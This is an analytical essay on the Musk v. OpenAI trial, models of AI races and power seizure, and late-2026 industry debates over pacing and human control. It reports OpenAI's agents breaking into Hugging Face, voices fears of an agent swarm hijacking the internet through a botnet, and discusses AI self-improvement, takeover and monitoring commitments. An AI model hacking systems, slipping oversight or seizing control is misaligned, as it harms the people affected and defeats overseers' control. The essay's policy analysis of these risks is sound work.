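Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of assets or the size of the profit cap, which allowed investors to receive more than $250 billion before the non-profit got the rest.

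One outsider noticed the problem early. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft that he planned a commercial venture, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott wrote this years before Musk sued, so he wasn't taking sides in the lawsuit. (Microsoft invested anyway.)

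### The case for Musk and the case for OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, for breach of contract among other things, as Metz (2024) reported. In August 2024, he filed the case that later went to trial. It rested mainly on the idea of a charitable trust, which exists when someone hands over property for a particular charitable purpose. The recipient must use it for that purpose.

Attorneys general usually enforce charitable trusts, and OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to enforce one. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, citing a California case in which a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and lung surgery was allowed to sue the university for not filling it properly. She was less sure that Musk's gifts had created a trust. In March 2025 she called that question a "toss-up" and refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk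 Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

Musk told the jury that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the non-profit as a shell since 2019. They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, the company gave up its commitment to safety and open source and enriched insiders instead. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity rather than to him.

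OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. Its lawyers said he had supported a for-profit company as long as he could control it, and had sued only after OpenAI succeeded without him and he had started a competitor, xAI. In 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, which fits that account.

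Both sides' accusations could be true. Musk owns a rival company and may have wanted control of OpenAI, but he could still have been cheated, and his motives don't change what happened to the charity's assets. Altman and Brockman could have misled Musk without breaking a charitable trust if his gifts had no conditions.

### "Maybe I should pass it to my children"

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The early emails support him, since he and Musk both wrote in 2015 that AI's power should not be concentrated.

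He then described a "hair-raising" moment in 2017, when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company after he died. Altman said Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI had made a similar claim in its January post, but that isn't independent support, because Altman runs OpenAI. Even in Altman's version, the remark sounds more like an idle thought than a plan.

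Musk answered the broader charge by saying that he wanted control only at the start. His September 2017 email supports this, and Altman confirmed that Musk had said so during the talks. But Altman also testified that Musk wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk testified that he was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his share of the company should reflect that. This explains why he wanted more equity than the others, but not what he planned for the company after his death.

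Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". His testimony is more useful on this point than Altman's because Sutskever tried to remove Altman in 2023 and had little reason to flatter him.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to persuade the jury not to believe Altman. He asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." Altman acknowledged that business associates had called him a liar. Two former directors also described concerns about his honesty. The jury didn't have to decide whether to believe Musk or Altman about 2017.

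### What the jury decided

On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The first two questions on the verdict form were whether the deadline had passed for his claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and for his claim of unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly. Jurors who answered yes had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done either, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026).

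The jury's finding was only advisory because a judge decides claims like Musk's, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. She accepted it the same day and formally adopted it on 20 May. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed, because it depended on the breach-of-trust claim against OpenAI.

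The cut-off dates were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three claims, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The first is three years before Musk filed the case. The order of events shows why it was a problem for him:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
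| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| August 2021 | Cut-off date for the first claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk files the case |

Musk's lawyers stressed the 2023 deal, which came after all three cut-off dates. The jurors gave no reasons, but Musk's public complaint in 2020 would have made it hard to argue that he had noticed nothing before 2023. His own case made this harder, because evidence that OpenAI had clearly abandoned its purpose in 2019 also suggested that he should have sued sooner.

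After his defeat, Musk wrote that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" as long as they hid it for a few years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But the jury found that he had known enough to sue years earlier, so its finding would hardly protect someone who had hidden the looting. He was right, though, that the court hadn't cleared OpenAI of his accusation.

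### Where the appeal stands

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Normally he would have to wait until the whole case ended, and the trial covered only its first phase. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. According to Mondaq's account, which follows the case past 10 August 2026, she had not issued one and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

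If Musk appeals, he will probably struggle, because when he knew enough to sue is mainly a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The advisory jury could complicate the appeal because its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeals court would therefore focus on the judge's own findings.

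Musk's companies have other cases against OpenAI. A trade secret case is already before the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026), and another case is in Texas (凤凰网, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026).

| Case | Accusation | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. Altman, first phase | OpenAI's leaders turned a charity to private gain | Dismissed as too late in May 2026 |
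| Musk v. Altman, second phase | OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition | Undecided in August 2026, with a mediator appointed |
| xAI's trade secrets case | OpenAI hired xAI's engineers to get its secrets | Dismissed, and xAI filed its appeal brief in August 2026 |
| X Corp and SpaceXAI v. OpenAI | OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market | Apple settled in September 2026, and OpenAI goes before a jury in March 2027 |

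The second phase of Musk v. Altman concerns the industry's structure more directly than the first. Musk and xAI say OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding rivals and made exclusive deals with Microsoft for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for further arguments before deciding. OpenAI has countersued Musk and xAI for unfair competition and interference with its business.

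### What is still in dispute

Musk sought initial control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, and his co-founders refused, according to documents that neither side seriously disputes. The documents also show that Brockman privately wanted Musk out, and that OpenAI later moved its staff and nearly all its technology out of the non-profit.

Other claims depend on what one side remembers or chose to publish. Besides the remark about his children, OpenAI says Musk had its researchers help fix Tesla's self-driving software in 2017 and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. Musk says his co-founders deceived him about their plans. Brockman's diary makes this plausible, but it can't show what Musk believed or when he stopped believing it. Many of the published emails also have passages blacked out.

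The court did not decide whether Musk's $38 million created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached any such trust, or how far a charity may go in turning its work into a business. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold non-profits to their purpose. Few donors could afford such a lawsuit, and Musk owned a competitor. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who settled for commitments from OpenAI in 2025 instead of taking it to court.

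## Do disputes among AI leaders reduce or increase the danger?

In 2017 Musk's co-founders stopped him from taking control of OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with it. People can cite the first event as evidence that disputes among AI leaders make everyone safer, and the second as evidence that they increase the danger. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether rivals could stop one another from seizing power or can only race to build more advanced AI.

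### How quarrels can keep power divided

An AI leader who wants more control usually needs colleagues to accept it. If Sutskever and Brockman had agreed to Musk's terms, he might now run OpenAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX. They could stop him by refusing, without a new law or a court order. But refusing one person doesn't prevent another from gaining control. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and the board tried and failed to remove him four years later.

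Colleagues who lose an argument can also leave. When Amodei and six others quit OpenAI, Altman could not stop them from taking their knowledge with them, and customers eventually got a choice between ChatGPT and Claude. A chief executive can demand less of the remaining staff because they could leave too.

In *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison defended the US Constitution's division of power by arguing that rivalry could protect liberty: "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He thought each branch of government also needed constitutional means to resist the others, such as the president's veto. AI leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk clearly have the ambition, but no constitution gives them comparable powers to block each other.

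Lawsuits let rivals force each other to hand over private records. The trial of Musk's claims produced hundreds of exhibits and testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Besides Brockman's diary, the public learned about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Jurors also heard that Musk had called a young safety researcher at OpenAI a "jackass" for warning him that a race to AGI could be unsafe.

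A former colleague may be better than a regulator at finding such things because he knows what to ask for and has a strong motive to ask. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Piedmont Exedra that the evidence about OpenAI's governance was "now permanently in the public record" even though the company had won.

But the records came out late. The public didn't read Brockman's 2017 diary entries until 2026, and a company trying to seize power might need only months. The court also confined itself to legal questions. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not let the AI researcher Stuart Russell tell the jury that AGI might cause human extinction, because she thought the word would be prejudicial. And exposure didn't change who was in charge. When the trial ended, the boards of OpenAI's non-profit and its company still differed by only one person.

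Disputes between rival AI companies can confuse the public as well as inform it. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have inside knowledge of AI but also sell it, publicly disagreed about whether it would destroy office jobs. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), their competing claims made it nearly impossible for policymakers and the public to know what was coming.

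### What scholars said after the trial

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries". She also saw a gap between the people who build AI and the people who have to live with it. Like the other scholars who commented on the verdict, she didn't praise the lawsuit as a check on power.

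Dorothy Lund, a professor at Columbia Law School, called the trial "a funny microcosm of this moment". She was struck that for-profit companies run by people like Musk and Altman, rather than the government, are developing such an important technology. If Musk had won, he might have removed Altman, but Musk's own for-profit company would still have been one of the main competitors.

Carl Tobias, of the University of Richmond's law school, thought the "dirty laundry" could hurt OpenAI's reputation, but he expected AI to advance even if another company led it. His view suggests that a lawsuit between two companies can have only a limited effect, since it might weaken one company but customers and engineers could then move to another.

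Kreps and Lund were commenting on one trial, not proposing a theory of rivalry, but their remarks suggest a weakness in the argument that rivalry reduces the danger. A dispute between two members of a small group may decide which of them has more power while leaving everyone outside the group with none.

### One company after another

Distrust helped create most of the companies in that circle. DeepMind, the first, was an exception. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve other problems. Google bought it in 2014.

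Musk had invested in DeepMind, but he and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 so that Google wouldn't reach powerful AI first.

Amodei's group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In a 2023 Fortune interview quoted in tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*, Amodei said OpenAI's early language models had led the group to conclude that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that this growth had to come with work on alignment.

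Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. Earlier that year he had complained that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct and promised an alternative that would seek the truth.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped dismiss Altman. The next month he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. They said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. The contrast with OpenAI was easy to see, though they didn't accuse it of giving in to such pressure.

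The founders may well have been sincere. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway, and who distrusts the people building it, has a reason to build it himself. But the same reasoning works for anyone who trusts himself more than his competitors, so it would justify starting any number of AI companies.

Vox explains that Anthropic thought it could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models itself. The founders' distrust could have led them to campaign against building the technology or to study its dangers at a university, but the disagreement about safety instead produced another company developing frontier AI.

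It is harder to say how much the new companies sped up AI development. The people who founded Anthropic would presumably have kept working on AI somewhere, and splitting researchers and chips among several companies might slow each of them down. But competition can still make a company less willing to spend time on precautions. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to be more careful. Yet in February 2026 the company weakened the central commitment of its safety framework, acknowledging that one company's pledge wouldn't last if its rivals had no such limits, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026).

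A larger number of developers also makes it more likely that one of them will make a bad decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines what happens to all of them. Suppose five responsible companies each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is:

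1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

Four companies that judged correctly could do nothing about the fifth.

Quarrels can also remove the people most likely to object. Amodei's group left OpenAI, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on its board after trying to dismiss Altman. People who leave can speak more freely, but they no longer vote on decisions or see unreleased models. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He said it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to PBS. His warning got attention, but Anthropic lost an employee who might have opposed a reckless decision from inside.

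### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal argument that rivalry is dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. They imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

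c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That can easily decide the race if capabilities run from 0 to 1, but rarely does if they run from 0 to 10.

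Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n teams, each chooses:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, it becomes more likely to win, and this gain doesn't shrink as the number of teams grows. But the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the chance of that is 1 ÷ n, so a team with more rivals expects to lose less by being reckless.

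If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the strongest team looks at its lead over the second strongest, Δ, and chooses:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If e is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead, it takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. This gives it a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of disaster is therefore highest when the race is close.

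These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. Knowing more about capabilities also tends to increase the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Less enmity always reduces the danger. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 while the importance of skill (μ) stays at 1, the risk for two teams that know each other's capabilities drops from 67 to 42 percent.

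Disputes among AI leaders affect all three factors. Founders who leave to start their own companies increase the number of teams, personal hatred increases enmity, and companies learn more about one another from lawsuits and leaks. In this model, each of these changes usually makes disaster more likely.

### What the model leaves out

The numbers follow from the chosen values and aren't estimates for the real industry, since nobody can measure μ or e for OpenAI and xAI. Enmity needn't be close to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first isn't worth that much, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy the company depends on.

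The model covers only accidents, which is a bigger problem for the question of power. If a chief executive won the race with AI that worked perfectly and then used it to rule everyone, this would count as a success for his team in the model. His rivals would be unhappy, but the model assumes that no team can block another, so it can't test Madison's argument.

The race also has a single winner, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies release new models every few months and watch what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for this and, of the race literature discussed here, comes closest to defending rivalry as a restraint.

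In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and if the more advanced company gets ahead of it, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, both hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. A company that pauses can count on its rival to be careful, because the rival would also lose everything in a disaster.

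That restraint may come too late for everyone else. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both companies race, and by 10 percent if both go only as fast as safety research. A constant risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits much as slower growth would. Pacing is then better for both companies only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about:

20 − 10 = 10 percent a year

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies would race if racing carried a 5 percent risk of disaster each year, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 40 percent. They would accept this risk because, in the model, they consider only their own lost profits, not other people's lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they cared about harm to society.

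They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, one of them can build a bigger lead before the other responds, so it has more reason to cheat. In the older model, a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut, while in the newer one it can also slow down when it sees that the rival has. The newer assumption fits today's companies better, since they can change their plans at any time. But under that assumption, the useful information is up-to-date knowledge of unreleased models, and a lawsuit over events from 2017 provides almost none of it.

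*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Anonymous participants were paired as rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round, for an average of ten rounds. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Strangers playing a short game have much less to lose than AI companies do, but the result fits Anthropic's explanation for weakening its commitment.

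### Can rivals block one another?

A simpler calculation fits the danger of a seizure of power better. Suppose each leader of an AI company has a 10 percent chance of trying to seize power. If there is only one leader and nobody can stop him, the risk is 10 percent. If there are three and none can stop the others, the risk that at least one takes power is:

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent

Three unchecked leaders are almost three times as dangerous as one, simply because there are more people who might try.

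Now suppose each rival has an even chance of blocking an attempt. A leader who tries has to get past two rivals, so his chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Each leader then has a 2.5 percent chance of both trying and succeeding, and the total risk is:

1 − 0.975³ ≈ 7.3 percent

Having three leaders is now safer than having one. The table gives the risk for other cases.

| Number of leaders | No rival can block | Each rival blocks 20% of attempts | Each rival blocks 50% of attempts |
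|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% | 3.1% |

With three leaders, each rival has to block about 41 percent of attempts before the group is as safe as a single leader. Below that, the extra leaders do more harm than good. (The 10 percent is only for illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely differs from person to person.)

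The calculation also assumes that rivals succeed or fail independently. They might fail together if both depended on the same cloud company, or if the president supported the person seizing power. If they always succeeded or failed together, and failed half of the time, an attempt would succeed half of the time rather than a quarter. The total risk would then be about 14 percent, higher than with a single leader.

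Rivalry could also change how many leaders try. Some might give up because they expected to fail, which would lower the total risk. Others might act first because they feared that a competitor would. If this fear raised each leader's chance of trying from 10 to 14 percent, the total risk would return to about 10 percent, even with a 50 percent chance of blocking. Suspicions like Musk's fear of Hassabis and his co-founders' fear of Musk could have this effect.

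To block the attempt, a rival would have to discover it in time and have AI good enough to find secret loyalties or defend against hacking. Someone with legal authority or physical force would also have to listen to the rival's warnings. Today's leading companies could perhaps do some of this, because their models are similar. If one of them used an intelligence explosion to get years ahead, the others could do much less.

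Past quarrels are weak evidence of whether they would succeed. Musk's co-founders could block him in 2017 because he needed their work, and OpenAI's employees could overrule the board in 2023 for the same reason. Both groups were using power over a company they worked in. When Musk tried from outside, through a lawsuit and a $97 billion offer, he failed to remove Altman or undo OpenAI's restructuring, despite having the largest fortune in the world.

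### The quarrel of November 2026

AI leaders most recently quarrelled in public over whether society should hand decisions to AI. Altman wrote in early November that "people should always be in control of the future" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Two weeks later, he and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with a gradual handover of control. Altman said preventing one would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with accidental and deliberate transfers of power (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

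Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on 22 November. In an essay quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He worried less about consent than about whether people could keep control. He found it hard to imagine them controlling AI that improved itself without limits or was a thousand times smarter than they were. He also rejected the "lazy" idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that companies only have to make it safe.

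Neither man named Anthropic. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing anonymous sources, that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report as saying that some employees associated with Amodei thought people would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

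Amodei called the suggestion that he held this view "absurd". In the post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy. Supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said it wouldn't justify autocracy even if true, and that the same argument applied "word for word" to AI.

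He was less firm about automating particular tasks. He thought this might need limits where AI destroyed jobs too quickly or built its own successors. He wrote that Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

His denial and Mills's report conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amodei described his own opinion and Mills described what people around him believed. Axios stood by its account in a follow-up, which Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reprints. People familiar with discussions at Anthropic still said the belief was common, but neither article established how many employees held it or which decisions they would hand over.

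The most striking evidence was an old Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, that mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Obsolete, the co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote the phrase in brackets in a question about the company's vision for a better world in "5, 10, 15 (=infinity!?) years". He may have been at least partly joking. The phrase is a reason to ask Kaplan what he meant, but it is poor evidence of the company's plans years later.

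People outside Anthropic hold this view too. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, told Axios that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though he added that some people who expect a handover don't think it would be good. The distinction matters because Wang also expects control to be hard to keep, and nobody accused him of wanting to give it up.

The quarrel did some good by exposing plans. Employees, investors and voters can now hold Amodei to his statement that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea". They also know about the slide, which Anthropic probably would not have chosen to publish. A company without rivals or opponents in court might never have had to answer questions about its plans.

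But the accusers had other reasons to speak. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than a week, and competitors privately feared that talk of giving up control would provoke a political backlash against all of them, according to Yeni Şafak. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without making their products any different from his.

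He has a point about the products, since all three companies sell AI that does more and more work on its own. Wang had anticipated such doubts by citing Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model. He also said Zuckerberg wanted every company to use most of its compute to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. Doing this would restrain Meta's rivals, but it would also help Meta catch up with them.

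The exchange didn't make it easier for one company to block another. Amodei's promise to keep people in charge doesn't let Altman inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, and Amodei can't make Altman stop training a model that fails Altman's own test. At most, the exchange made it more embarrassing for any of the leaders to break his word.

The three men were also arguing about humans losing control of AI, which is a different danger from rule by a few people. AI that obeyed a handful of executives would still be under human control. The AI researcher Gary Marcus came closer to the problem of concentrated power in his response to the quarrel. He supported democratic oversight but said that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous AI products companies release, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026).

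## Is it safer when AI companies cooperate?

An AI company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason in mid-2026 for not pausing by itself, though it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this a collective action problem: all the companies might be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and no company did.

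### What each company needs to know about the other

Suppose two companies can each either race or pace themselves, which means building only as fast as safety work can keep up. The table gives made-up values for each outcome, with company A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like it best when both pace. But if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing, so A races too. What A does therefore depends on what it expects of B. If p is the chance that B will pace, pacing is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should pace if:

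4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3

Two companies that both want to slow down will still race if each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other will keep its word. If an inspector raised each company's confidence in the other to 70 percent, both would slow down, even though what they want would be the same as before.

Trust isn't enough if a company gains more by racing alone than it does when both companies pace. If racing against a company that paces is worth 5 points instead of 3, A does better by racing whatever B does. To deter cheating, the average penalty has to be more than 1 point. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, each one caught has to lose more than 2 points, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces only embarrassment.

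### From a petition to a plan

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. According to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies, but that some of those companies might refuse.

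On 12 September Amodei took up the petition's phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, though he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

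His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

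The evaluators matter most for the problem in the table, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were really pacing themselves. Amodei compared them to supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to the same outlet's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

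Musk's version could concentrate power further, because it would give a few executives exclusive access to the best AI, which is what worries Davidson and colleagues. A slowdown avoids this problem only if it also covers the models that companies build and use internally.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had also called for restrictions on chip sales to China so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

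### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an agreement with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
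- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and making sure someone fixes the problems

Under the Accord, each company finds its own auditor. The Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

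No public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that ignores them, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break it but didn't say what they would be. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time.

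Zuckerberg praised the layers of auditing, but a board committee at Meta or SpaceX could learn about a dangerous model and still be unable to overrule him or Musk. Anthropic's committee might have more influence, since its founders don't choose most of the board.

None of the promises limits how fast the companies may go. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

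### What the companies have done since

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. The companies had not managed to arrange such limits among themselves.

OpenAI began an internal project called "pacing 2.0" to decide when AI that continuously improves itself becomes too powerful to develop or release, according to Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development*. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has adopted a charter and is focusing on rules for reporting hacks and rogue models, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

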